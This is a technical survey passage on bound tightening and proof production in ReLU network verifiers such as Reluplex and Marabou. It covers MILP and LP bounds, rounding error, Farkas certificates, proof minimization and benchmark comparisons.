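### Networks inside larger optimization problems

Engineers sometimes train a ReLU network to approximate a complicated physical process, then include the network in an optimization problem. In *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, Grimstad and Andersson compare six ways to tighten the network's bounds before Gurobi solves the problem.

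Their first set of problems uses two networks that approximate random quadratic functions. The solver minimizes the output of one network while holding the output of the other at a fixed value. There were five problems for each number of inputs. Each problem had a total limit of 600 seconds, and each MILP used to compute a bound had a limit of one second. The table gives the average total time for four of the methods and, in brackets, the number of problems solved.

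| Inputs | Interval propagation | LPs | MILPs over earlier layers | MILPs over the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 s (5) | 0.51 s (5) | 4.0 s (5) | 36.9 s (5) |
| 4 | 3.6 s (5) | 1.7 s (5) | 8.9 s (5) | 84.8 s (5) |
| 5 | 204 s (4) | 144 s (4) | 109 s (5) | 320 s (5) |
| 6 | 433 s (2) | 393 s (2) | 274 s (5) | 542 s (3) |

As the problems became harder, the fastest method changed from interval propagation (up to three inputs) to LPs (four inputs) and then to MILPs over the earlier layers (five or six inputs). For six inputs, computing bounds with the whole-network MILPs took an average of 473 of the 600 seconds, which left little time for the final problem.

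The second application was an offshore oil field with eight wells. The solver chose how to route and restrict the flow from each well to maximize oil production. Eight networks modeled the wells, and two modeled the pressure drop in the pipes leading up to the platform. Grimstad and Andersson built a shallow and a deep version of each network with the same number of ReLUs. The final problem had a one-hour limit, excluding the time for computing bounds.

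| Bounds from | Shallow: bounds (s) | Shallow: final problem (s) | Deep: bounds (s) | Deep: final problem (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.3 | timed out | 0.3 | timed out |
| LPs, one pass | 1.3 | timed out | 1.4 | timed out |
| LPs, repeated | 2.5 | timed out | 11.4 | timed out |
| MILPs over earlier layers | 18.6 | 2,383 | 220 | timed out |
| MILPs with later layers relaxed | 115 | timed out | 274 | timed out |
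| Whole-network MILPs, 60 s each | 613 | 20 | 3,543 | 57 |
| Whole-network MILPs, no limit | 613 | 20 | 10,161 | 5 |

Here the bounds that took the most computation were clearly worthwhile. On the deep version, with bounds from the faster methods, the solver had not found a feasible solution after an hour. The operating conditions fix the outputs of the two pipe networks to known pressures, and only the whole-network MILPs made full use of this. For the deep pipe networks, the average interval width was 13.4 with interval propagation, 6.3 with a single pass of LPs, and 0.66 with the whole-network MILPs. The extra computation is even more worthwhile if an operator solves many similar problems, as long as the bounds remain valid for all of them.

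Grimstad and Andersson also tested backward tightening on ten small random networks. They narrowed the allowed output from [−1, 1] to exactly 0 and measured how much this reduced the average interval width.

- **One pass of LPs:** 0.06%
- **Repeated LPs:** 1.4%
- **MILPs over the whole network:** 24%

Part of the reason is that backward steps are weak in long equations, as described earlier. If a neuron has n inputs with equal weights and equally wide intervals, its own interval must shrink by more than a fraction 1 − 1/n of its width before the row rule tightens any input.

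But linear relaxations can use an output constraint to tighten bounds more than these figures suggest. Kotha and colleagues used INVPROP to narrow the intervals in one layer of a control network about 100-fold. They worked backward from the last hidden layer, whereas Grimstad and Andersson processed the layers from input to output in every pass. The networks and output constraints also differed, so it is unclear how much of the difference in tightening comes from the layer order.

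### LP bounds compared with MILP bounds

In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) studied how the best choice of bound tightening depends on the network. They trained 96 digit classifiers with four architectures, two kinds of regularization (a penalty on large weights), three penalty strengths and four thresholds for removing small weights. For every neuron, they computed bounds with an LP and with a MILP over the earlier layers, allowing up to one hour per bound.

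The LP bounds were usually close to the MILP bounds and took much less time to compute. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, an LP bound was twice as large as the MILP bound. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. Removing more small weights or increasing the penalty shortened the MILP runs more than the LP runs.

They then tested the bounds on robustness queries for one network of each architecture, with ten images per configuration and a one-hour limit. The third option, a very simple bound they call naive, is the largest upper bound in the previous layer times the largest row sum of absolute weights, plus the largest absolute bias. In the running example, it gives both hidden neurons the range −1 to 1 and limits z to 2, whereas interval propagation limits z to 1.2.

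The solver solved the most queries to optimality with MILP bounds and the fewest with naive bounds. LP bounds did better overall when queries whose upper and lower limits were within 1% of each other also counted as successes. They beat MILP bounds on a network with two layers of 800 neurons, but MILP bounds were best on the deepest networks. Even naive bounds worked well on shallow networks, so the tighter intervals from ordinary propagation would probably have been enough there.

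Badilla and colleagues recommend LP bounds as a rule of thumb. They also suggest using naive bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers, but did not test this combination. The one-hour limit for each query excluded the time spent computing bounds, which favors the MILPs. With only ten images per configuration, small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

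### What Reluplex and Marabou use

Reluplex and Marabou have adopted some of these ideas, often in a different form. Like SCIP, Reluplex avoids checking all its rows at every step, but its schedule depends on pivots instead of changed bounds. Marabou's preprocessor resembles presolving in a mixed-integer solver.

Marabou's test for skipping LPs by evaluating the network checks only which phase a neuron can be in, whereas the general filter checks whether a bound can be tightened. In the running example, evaluating the network at x = 0.5 shows that neuron 1 can be active, which is enough for Marabou to skip the LP for the neuron's upper bound. The general filter would need the input x = 1, where the neuron reaches that bound.

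Iterative propagation is a stronger but slower form of probing. Marabou uses each trial only to fix the tested neuron, whereas ordinary probing can also compare the two trials to tighten the bounds of every other variable.

The seven network-level analyses that Wu and colleagues list for Marabou 2.0 do not include reduced-cost tightening or inequalities learned from dual solutions. Reduced costs need an objective, and a verification query has none because it only tests whether a solution exists. A verifier could supply one by maximizing the output, as in the calculation above. Learned inequalities would suit a simplex-based verifier particularly well, since they would let it solve slow LPs at the root and reuse the results at later search states, where solving hundreds of new LPs would take too long.

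In the optional mode that passes the whole query to Gurobi, Marabou can also benefit from Gurobi's own bound tightening during the search.

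## Rounding error and proofs for derived bounds

The calculations so far used exact arithmetic. Reluplex and Marabou use double-precision floating-point numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, so most operations round their results. A bound that rounding makes slightly too loose at worst causes the solver some extra work, but one that is slightly too tight can make it miss a counterexample.

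Consider a network with inputs p in [0, 0.7] and q in [0, 0.1]. Each input feeds its own hidden neuron with weight 1, and the output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs. The query is whether the output can be at least 0.8. It can, at p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, so the correct answer is SAT. But in double precision, 0.7 + 0.1 gives 0.7999999999999999. The row rule then derives an upper bound below 0.8, and the solver returns UNSAT.

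A small tolerance when comparing bounds would prevent this mistake, but errors can grow. A pivot on a coefficient of 10⁻⁶ divides the whole row by that number, which multiplies any error already in the row by a million. An error can also make the solver fix a neuron in the wrong phase. If a neuron's pre-activation can reach 10⁻⁷ but the solver derives an upper bound of −10⁻⁷, the solver treats the neuron as inactive and excludes every input that activates it. If all the counterexamples are among those inputs, the solver wrongly returns UNSAT.

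Anyone can easily detect a false SAT answer by running the supposed counterexample through the network, but an UNSAT answer comes with nothing comparable to test.

### Reluplex's safeguards

Katz and colleagues chose floating point for Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers, which are general-purpose tools for logical formulas with arithmetic and typically compute exactly. On the eight simple ACAS Xu queries described earlier, two of the solvers solved two queries each within four hours, and the other two solvers solved none. They attribute these poor results to both the solvers' exact arithmetic and their lack of direct support for ReLUs.

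To keep errors small, Reluplex tries to avoid pivoting on very small coefficients. After every 5,000 pivots, it also uses the original equations to recalculate each variable that was basic at the start from the current values of the others, and adds up the differences from the stored values. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, Reluplex rebuilds the tableau from the original equations, using a short series of pivots that leads to the same basic variables. Most of the experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

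Katz and colleagues state that testing for error and rebuilding the tableau increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. The rebuild also uses floating point, though it introduces less error because it involves fewer pivots. The test measures errors in the variables' values, not in their bounds. If a faulty row has already produced a bound that is too tight, rebuilding the tableau corrects the row but not the bound.

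### Proving a contradiction with one vector

Another approach is to accept that the solver may make errors and have a simpler program check its answer. Isac and colleagues added this to Marabou in 2022. For each UNSAT answer, Marabou can write a proof tree that matches the search tree, with a certificate at every leaf.

The certificate for a leaf is a vector of multipliers, one for each equation. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them gives a single equation Σ c_i x_i = 0. Within the current bounds, the largest possible value of its left side is

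Σ c_i u(x_i) over the positive coefficients + Σ c_i l(x_i) over the negative ones

If this is below 0, no values within the bounds can satisfy the equation. A version of Farkas' lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities, guarantees that such a vector exists whenever the linear constraints have no solution. The solver can obtain this vector during the simplex run, because every tableau row is a weighted sum of the original equations.

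Checking the vector takes only multiplications, additions and a comparison. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check such certificates grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the numbers.

### Bounds with their own vectors

A contradiction often depends on bounds that the solver derived earlier, so the proof must justify those too. Marabou keeps one vector for each variable's current lower bound and one for its current upper bound, because a run can include many thousands of tightenings and storing a proof for each would use too much memory. Each vector records how to derive that bound from the ground bounds, which are those given in the query, set by case splits or added as lemmas (explained below).

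When the solver derives a new upper bound from x_i = Σ c_j x_j, it updates the vector in the same way as the bound:

f_u(x_i) := Σ c_j f_u(x_j) over the positive coefficients + Σ c_j f_l(x_j) over the negative ones + the vector for the equation itself

The vectors f_u and f_l correspond to upper and lower bounds, and ground bounds have zero vectors. If a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, f_u − f_l is the certificate for the leaf. For the ACAS Xu encoding, which has 910 variables and 605 equations, these vectors hold about 1.1 million numbers in total, regardless of how many bounds the solver has derived.

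A vector can only combine linear constraints, so it can't justify a deduction that uses the ReLU itself. Marabou records such a deduction as a lemma, which contains the vector for the bound the solver started from and the name of the ReLU rule it applied. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list, which contains the five ReLU rules given earlier. The new bound then counts as a ground bound at that node and everywhere below it.

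### A certificate for the example network

The running example has five equations:

1. x − b1 = 0
2. −x − b2 = 0
3. y1 + y2 − z = 0
4. y1 − b1 − a1 = 0
5. y2 − b2 − a2 = 0

Suppose the query requires z ≥ 1.1 and the solver has split on neuron 1. In the active branch, the split adds b1 ≥ 0 and a1 ≤ 0. Equation 1 then gives x ≥ 0, with the vector (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Equation 2 gives b2 ≤ 0, and the update rule gives this bound the vector

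−1 · (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)

Adding the first two equations gives −b1 − b2 = 0, which proves b2 ≤ 0 directly from the split. The ReLU rule for inactive neurons then gives y2 ≤ 0, and the solver stores this as a lemma together with the vector.

The certificate for the leaf is (1, 0, 1, −1, 0). It combines equations 1, 3 and 4 into

x + a1 + y2 − z = 0

The left side is at most 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the branch has no solution. In the inactive branch, y1 ≤ 0 and a lemma gives y2 ≤ 0.2. Equation 3 alone rules out this branch, because its left side is at most 0 + 0.2 − 1.1 = −0.9.

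### What the first proofs cost and caught

Isac and colleagues tested proof production on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which 113 were UNSAT. Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking them was on average 66.5% faster than solving the queries. They turned off the tightening methods that proof mode did not support, so the 5.7% does not include the slowdown from losing those methods.

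The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and checking failed for 77 of them, across 16 queries. Isac and colleagues passed these 77 leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which took at most 20 seconds per leaf to show that all were UNSAT. Marabou's answers were therefore correct even though its certificates for these leaves were wrong.

In a later test, Isac and colleagues found one unsound result from PICID, the Marabou-based solver that learns clauses, and the proof showed which steps could have caused it. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed checking. If a vector fails PICID's own test, PICID marks that step as a hole, which an exact solver still has to prove.

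The checker can also make errors. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker written in a language that supports formal proofs, and proves the version of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on. But Isac and colleagues note that this checker lacks support for basic optimizations, which limits it to small networks. PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. The independent checker Carcara can then check them in exact arithmetic, though Carcara is not formally verified.

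These proofs treat the network as an exact mathematical function, so even a correct proof does not cover rounding in the deployed network's computations.

### Making the proofs smaller

A proof grows with the search tree, which can be exponentially large. Some proofs will probably always be long, because short proofs for every UNSAT query would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory. In a later test on the ACAS Xu queries, Isac and colleagues found that proofs contained about 302,000 vectors on average. Each vector has 605 numbers, so storing all the vectors of an average proof in full would take about 1.5 gigabytes.

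Many lemmas turn out to be unnecessary. In the active branch above, the solver would also derive y1 ≤ 1 from b1 ≤ 1, but y1 does not appear in the final combined equation. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* removes such lemmas as soon as the solver closes a leaf:

1. Compute the combined equation and find the bounds it uses.
2. Keep the lemmas that supplied those bounds.
3. Repeat this for the vectors of the lemmas kept, considering only earlier lemmas.
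4. Delete a lemma if the solver has finished the whole subtree below it and no proof there has used it.

A further step removes lemmas that a proof uses but doesn't need. In an example from Isac and colleagues, a lemma lowers one variable's upper bound from 1 to 0, which makes the left side of the combined equation at most −2. Without the lemma, the maximum is −1, which is still a contradiction, so the solver can drop it. One version tries to remove the lemmas with the smallest effect first. A "global" version starts with those that depend on the most other lemmas.

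The table compares ordinary proof production with the global version. The figures are averages over queries that all versions solved.

| Benchmark | Vectors per proof | Solving time (s) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 | 66.4 → 8.2 |
| Control certificates | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 | 13.8 → 2.8 |
| Digit classifier | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 | 1,633 → 365 |
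| Wine classifier | 55,343 → 34,847 | 60.9 → 60.0 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| Text classifiers | 55,067 → 10,063 | 14.7 → 15.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

On the digit classifier, checking a proof originally took longer than finding it. Minimization reversed this and cost only 10% more solving time.

The biggest practical gain was in memory. With a limit of 16 gigabytes, ordinary proof production ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. With only the first four steps, it never ran out, and the number of UNSAT queries solved rose from 82 to 107. The versions that also dropped lemmas that had little effect solved 104 and 96 of them. Most of the benefit therefore came from the simplest method, which on its own reduced the ACAS Xu proofs by 80%.

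### Proofs for a simplified network

In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose reducing the network before proving anything about it. They combine Marabou with CORA, a tool that removes groups of neurons with similar bounds and adds the range of their contribution to the next layer's biases. Removing neuron 2 from the running example would make the output y1 plus any number from 0 to 0.2.

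The reduced network allows every output of the original and possibly more. If no output of the reduced network is bad, the property also holds for the original. In the example, z is now at most 1.2, which refutes z ≥ 1.3 but not z ≥ 1.1. For z ≥ 1.1, the verifier would have to restore some of the detail and try again.

The complete proof has two parts. Marabou proves that the reduced query is UNSAT, and separate rules prove that the reduced network covers the original. A checker can verify the coverage by recomputing the intervals layer by layer, in exact arithmetic if necessary. Fewer neurons should mean fewer splits and shorter proofs, but Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and report no measurements.

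### Strong deduction or checkable proofs

Marabou's proof mode covers interval tightening on single rows, the ReLU rules and case splits, and PICID extends this coverage to learned clauses. Wu and colleagues confirm that proof mode works with only some of Marabou's features. It does not support DeepPoly, which is Marabou's default analysis, or the slower network-level analyses. A user who wants a proof must therefore do without some of the strongest deductions, and the extra case splits that result can lengthen both the search and the proof.

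Marabou preprocesses the query before it starts producing a proof, so the proof applies only to the preprocessed query. If a rounding error in the initial propagation pass sets a wrong phase, the checker can't detect it. PICID has the same limitation.

The verifier NeuralSAT makes a different compromise. It uses stronger deduction and writes shorter, less detailed proofs. These leave more work to its checker, which uses floating-point arithmetic.

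### Certifying the stronger bounds

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN as methods that produce dual certificates, which are weights on the constraints of a relaxation. These certificates are much like Marabou's vectors, but Marabou's proof system has no way to justify the relaxation. Isac and colleagues give this as the reason such analyses are harder to support.

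For DeepPoly, a new kind of lemma could state a line instead of a bound. A line y ≤ sb + t is valid between l and u if it is at or above the ReLU at both ends, because the ReLU is convex. The checker would only have to confirm two inequalities:

sl + t ≥ 0 and su + t ≥ u

For a lower line y ≥ αb, it would confirm that α is between 0 and 1. If rounding pushed an upper line slightly too low, the solver could raise t a little before recording it.

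In the running example, the two upper lines are y1 ≤ (5b1 + 1)/6 and y2 ≤ (b2 + 1)/6. Adding them to equation 3, 5/6 of equation 1 and 1/6 of equation 2 gives

(2x + 1)/3 − z ≥ 0

The left side is at most 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so two line lemmas and one vector would prove the query UNSAT without a split. However, the lines change whenever l and u do, so each search state may need new lemmas for hundreds of neurons.

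*TorchLean* (2026) checks interval and CROWN bounds in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its checker recalculates each bound from the bounds it depends on, rounds the result and the certificate's value to the same grid, and compares them. For a search with case splits, checking time grows linearly with the number of leaves.

Bounds from an LP would need the same line lemmas, with multipliers taken from the LP solver's dual solution. Small errors in the multipliers need not invalidate the proof, because the checker can recompute the bound from the multipliers it receives. If some variables no longer cancel exactly, the checker can use their known bounds, which makes the result slightly looser.

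Backward bounds are proved the same way, with the output constraint as another ground bound. For z ≥ 0.9, the inequality above certifies the earlier bound x ≥ 0.85. The lemmas must also be in chronological order, so that no bound is used in its own proof. Marabou's proof minimization already numbers them for this purpose.

A MILP bound is harder to certify because the MILP solver reaches it by its own branching. Deriving the earlier bound y7 + y8 ≤ 2 took three leaves, so its proof would be a tree with a certificate at each of the three leaves. If the solver tightened the bounds of hundreds of neurons this way, the full proof could contain hundreds of such trees.

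A solver could run DeepPoly or LPs and write proofs only for the bounds that closed a branch or fixed a phase. PICID already does something similar with lemmas, writing a lemma's proof only after its analysis shows that the final proof needs the lemma.

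## How much tightening prunes and what it costs

Every tightening method adds computation in the hope of saving more of it later. Researchers measure the result in four main ways.

- **Share of neurons fixed.** This is the share of ReLUs whose phase the bounds determine. It doesn't depend on hardware, and a researcher can count fixed neurons without running a search. But fixing a neuron saves little if the search would never have split on it.
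- **Search states visited.** This measures pruning directly but leaves out the time spent at each state.
- **Time per state.** This includes the tightening itself, the simplex steps and any attempts to repair violated ReLU constraints.
- **Queries solved within a time limit.** This is closest to what users care about, but it depends on the limit and on how many test queries happen to lie near it.

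### The break-even condition

Suppose a solver visits N0 states without a certain tightening method and spends time t on each. With the method, it visits N1 states and spends an additional time c on each. The method saves time overall if

N1(t + c) < N0 · t

This is the same as c/t < N0/N1 − 1. A method that halves the number of states therefore reduces the total solving time if it takes less time per state than everything else the solver does. A method that removes 90% of the states reduces the total if it takes less than nine times as long per state as everything else.

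In the running example with z ≥ 1.1, a solver that uses only forward interval propagation visits three states, the root and the two phases of neuron 1. With back-substitution it visits only the root, so back-substitution saves time if c is less than 2t.

The condition assumes that t stays the same, but fixing neurons often lowers t because the solver has fewer ReLU constraints to repair. If a method runs only at the root and takes time C, the condition becomes C < (N0 − N1) · t.

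If the solver would answer a query at the root anyway, N0 and N1 are both 1, and extra tightening only adds time. On a hard query, fixing a few neurons near the root can remove most of the tree. N0 isn't known in advance, so it is hard to predict whether extra tightening will save time on a given query.

### Search trees in Reluplex

Katz and colleagues observed that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, or 30 neurons in an ACAS Xu network, was often enough to settle the rest. The table below gives their total case splits, and its last column divides the running time by the number of splits.

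| Property | Networks | Average maximum depth | Total splits | Seconds per split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead | 42 | 22 | 52,080 | 0.54 |
| Low "clear of conflict" score for a distant, slower intruder | 41 | 47 | 1,522,384 | 0.26 |
| "Strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | 1 | 46 | 58,914 | 0.33 |
| "Clear of conflict" never the worst advisory for a distant, slower intruder | 1 | 55 | 88,388 | 0.005 |

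For the first property, Reluplex made an average of 1,240 splits per network, while a complete tree of depth 22 would have about 4.2 million. For the third property, it made 58,914 splits, while a complete tree of depth 46 would have about 7 · 10¹³. Most branches must therefore have closed long before the maximum depth.

Bound tightening is only one possible reason for the pruning, since the simplex method and conflict analysis also prune the tree. Katz and colleagues did not run a test without tightening to isolate its effect.

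The time per split varied by a factof about 100, even though all the networks are the same size. The t in the break-even condition can therefore vary between queries for the same solver, and a method that saves time overall on one query may not on another, even if it removes the same share of states.

### An illustration with assumed costs

Reluplex took 19,355 seconds on the third property in the table. If every split opened two states, it visited about 118,000 states and spent about 0.16 seconds on each. The illustration below uses N0 = 118,000 and t = 0.16 seconds, and adds one tightening method at every state. The values of c are rough assumptions for an ACAS Xu network, based on the operation counts and times in earlier sections.

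| Method added at every state | Assumed c (s) | N1 must be below | Share of states it must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.0001 | 117,900 | 0.06% |
| DeepPoly | 0.005 | 114,400 | 3% |
| α-CROWN, 20 iterations | 0.9 | 17,800 | 85% |
| LPs for every neuron | 5 | 3,700 | 97% |

DeepPoly would have to remove only one state in 33 to save time, which makes it a reasonable default. The LPs would have to remove nearly the whole tree if the solver ran them at every state. But if it ran them only at the root, they would take as long as processing about 31 states, so they would save time by removing 32 of the 118,000. This is why solvers tend to run their slowest methods before the first split.

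A faster simplex engine makes extra tightening harder to justify, because it lowers t and leaves c unchanged. If t fell to 0.08 seconds, DeepPoly would have to remove 6% of the states instead of 3%.

### Giving Reluplex better starting bounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of deduction in a simplex-based verifier, in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*. They computed symbolic bounds once per query, which took less than a second, then passed them to Reluplex and compared the running time with that of Reluplex alone. Much like ReluVal, their method uses an interval for the output of each unfixed neuron.

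The test had 25 robustness queries on one ACAS Xu network, with five input points and five perturbation sizes for each point.

| Input point | Reluplex alone (s) | With symbolic bounds (s) | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 879 | 368 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 8,451 | 412 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 1,615 | 115 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 1,831 | 483 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 20,216 | 3,698 | 5.5 |
| All | 32,992 | 5,076 | 6.5 |

Tightening took at most 25 seconds and saved about 27,900 seconds of search. One query accounts for 43% of the original total, so the overall ratio could have been misleading, but the median query also became about six times as fast.

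Nearly all of the gain came from UNSAT queries. On the 19 queries that both versions found UNSAT, total time fell from 31,571 to 4,529 seconds. On the five that both found SAT, it fell from 184 to 105 seconds, and one query accounted for the whole improvement. Two of the other SAT queries slowed slightly, from 39 to 45 seconds and from 5 to 7.

On the remaining query, Reluplex alone returned SAT, but with the symbolic bounds it returned UNSAT. Li and colleagues suspect a floating-point error. Running the reported counterexample through the network would show whether the SAT answer was correct.

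The speed-up would probably be smaller in current tools. Reluplex had no network-level reasoning of its own, so even simple symbolic bounds added new information. Marabou now runs DeepPoly at every search state by default, so better starting bounds would add less.

### Fixed neurons and the time they take

The same researchers counted how many neurons different methods fix in digit classifiers. In these queries, only pixels with a brightness of at least 1 − δ can change, and they can take any value from their original brightness up to 1. A larger δ therefore lets more pixels change, some of them over a wider range. The table gives the number of fixed neurons in a network with six layers of 200 ReLUs.

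| Bounds from | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.6 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 472 | 247 | 181 | 63 |
| Symbolic bounds | 1,176 | 790 | 250 | 323 |
| Planet | 1,189 | 1,089 | 772 | 15,823 |

The times are for a different image from the same data set. They seem to be totals over six values of δ, since the last figure exceeds the one-hour limit per run.

Planet, which uses the triangle relaxation, took about 49 times as long as the symbolic method. At δ = 0.1, it left 11 neurons unfixed, compared with 24 for the symbolic method. At δ = 0.4, it left 111 unfixed, compared with 410, which could make a far larger difference to the search. The best method for a given network can therefore change with the size of the input region. On a network with nine layers of 200 ReLUs, the symbolic method still fixed 1,773 of 1,800 neurons at δ = 0.1, but Planet timed out.

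More computation doesn't always give tighter bounds. Li and colleagues also combined their method with zonotopes, symmetric shapes that can represent some relationships between neurons' values. They prove that for a fully connected ReLU network whose inputs have independent intervals, the zonotope version gives the same bounds as the interval version. In the test, it fixed the same number of neurons but took about twice as long. Zonotopes did help on networks with max-pooling layers.

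### Marabou against ReluVal

When Marabou appeared in 2019, its developers compared it with ReluVal on 180 ACAS Xu queries, using four cores and a one-hour limit. Marabou was generally slower, even though it already had symbolic bounds. Its developers took this as a sign that it needed more network-level reasoning, which is central to ReluVal.

The two tools differ in much more than their bounds, however. ReluVal repeatedly bisects the input region and doesn't use simplex. Marabou ran in a divide-and-conquer mode that tried each query for five seconds and, if it was still unsolved, split the input region into four parts and multiplied the time limit by 1.5. This mode also benefits from deduction, because bounds are tighter on smaller regions. Solving all the parts often takes less time than solving the original query, even on a single core.

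The gap narrowed with more cores, and Marabou was faster on average with 64. Adding cores doesn't tighten any bound for a given region, so the reversal suggests that how each tool divided its work also mattered. The comparison is consistent with the developers' explanation but doesn't separate it from other causes.

### Marabou 2.0 against an early version

Wu and colleagues timed Marabou 2.0 against an early version of the tool on 745 queries from four applications:

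- finding infinite loops in robot navigation
- testing a traffic-sign classifier under haze
- checking the robustness of activation patterns in ACAS Xu networks
- explaining the predictions of a digit classifier

Each run had one core, 8 gigabytes of memory and one hour of processor time, and neither version used an external solver. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries (57%) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35%). Its median peak memory use was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for the early version.

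These figures describe the tool as a whole, so they don't show how much of the speed-up came from DeepPoly. The early version already had symbolic bound propagation, and between the versions the developers also replaced the search procedure, sped up preprocessing and changed how the simplex engine represents case splits.

Luck also has a large effect on how long individual SAT queries take. The early version took 1,763 seconds on one robot-navigation query and Marabou 2.0 took half a second, while on another the early version took 0.2 seconds and Marabou 2.0 took 25.5 seconds. On SAT queries, a small change in search order can matter more than the quality of the bounds, so UNSAT queries are better for measuring pruning.

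### Separating bounds from branching

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* treats Reluplex, Planet and other verifiers as versions of one algorithm that differ in how they bound a subproblem, what they split and how they choose the next split. Combining the strengths of existing tools with a new way to choose splits made verification almost 100 times as fast in some cases. That figure includes the effects of both bounding and branching.

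A toy network from the same work shows why a small improvement in a bound may have a large effect or none. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons with pre-activations x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2. The output is minus the sum of the two ReLU outputs, and the property to verify is that the output always exceeds −5.

Each pre-activation lies between −4 and 4, so interval propagation gives the output a lower bound of −8 and the solver has to search. With back-substitution, the two upper lines add up to 4, so the lower bound becomes −4, which proves the property at the root. A bound of −5.1 would also have removed most of the error, but it would not have proved the property at the root. Average bound widths can therefore be a poor guide to pruning.

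The researchers also identify LP solving time as a bottleneck that can grow quickly with network size. They kept their test networks relatively small so that this wouldn't obscure the effect of other choices, but LP bounds that are worth computing on such networks may not be worth computing on larger ones. They also varied the perturbation size on the same network and found that a query's difficulty depends on both perturbation size and network size.

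### Avoiding the solver altogether

Tightening saves the most when it answers a query without any search. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain neural network predictions. An explanation here is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. To find one, the procedure goes through the inputs one at a time, using a verification query to check whether freeing each input could change the prediction.

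An earlier method sends every query to a MILP solver. Gomes and colleagues first run interval propagation, the fastest method available. They skip the MILP if this proves that the prediction can't change. Otherwise, they use the resulting bounds to tighten the MILP and remove the binary variables of fixed neurons.

This reduced the time to find an explanation by up to 89.26%, making the procedure up to nine times as fast, with the largest gains on larger networks. An interval pass is so much faster than a MILP that it is worthwhile even if it succeeds only occasionally. The intervals are narrowest at the start, when most inputs are still fixed. They widen as the procedure frees more inputs, so the pass probably proves less. Gomes and colleagues did not test DeepPoly, which takes longer but could eliminate more MILPs.

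### Why the published results are hard to compare

The studies use different networks, perturbation sizes and machines. A method that runs well on a graphics processor can look much better in a study that uses one than in a study that doesn't. In the 2023 verification competition, α-β-CROWN solved 721 queries and Marabou solved 594. α-β-CROWN used a graphics processor and Marabou did not, so the results don't show how the two would compare on the same hardware. Marabou had the highest score of the tools that ran without a graphics processor.

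Averaging times over only the solved queries, which already distorted the times for joint constraints, can even reverse a result. Two groups of five UNSAT robot-navigation queries in Wu and colleagues' data show this. The table gives the number of queries solved and their average time.

| Queries | Early Marabou | Marabou 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First group (5) | 5 (199 s) | 5 (32 s) |
| Second group (5) | 0 | 5 (507 s) |
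| Both groups (10) | 5 (199 s) | 10 (270 s) |

Marabou 2.0 was faster on all ten queries, but its average time is higher because that average includes five hard queries that the early version never finished. Counting each timeout as 3,600 seconds would raise the early version's average to about 1,900 seconds. A fair comparison should either do this or use only queries that both versions solved, though the second option is biased because it leaves out the hard queries on which tightening helps most.

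The mix of easy and hard queries matters just as much. Extra tightening only adds overhead on easy queries, as Shmuel and Katz found for joint constraints and Wu, Barrett and colleagues found for backward analysis. A benchmark with many easy queries can therefore make a useful method look slow, while one made up of queries the baseline can barely solve can exaggerate the method's benefit.

### The methods side by side

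No published study appears to have tested all seven of Marabou's network-level analyses on the same queries. Shmuel and Katz came closest, but they tested only DeepPoly, forward-backward LPs and joint constraints.

The table below gives the best available measurement for each method. Multiplication counts are for both bounds of a neuron in the last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network. The measurements come from different experiments, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods.

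| Method | Work per neuron | Information used | When it runs | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row and ReLU rules | 100 multiplications | One constraint at a time, including the output constraint | Before and during the search | Achterberg: turning propagation off in SCIP's search raised the time by 17% |
| Symbolic intervals | About 500 multiplications | Earlier layers, with exact expressions only for fixed neurons | Before the search in this test | Li and colleagues: Reluplex 6.5 times as fast |
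| DeepPoly/CROWN | About 20,500 multiplications | All earlier layers, with one upper and one lower line per ReLU | Every state in Marabou | Zhao and colleagues: 62 of 85 queries solved, compared with 37 for interval propagation |
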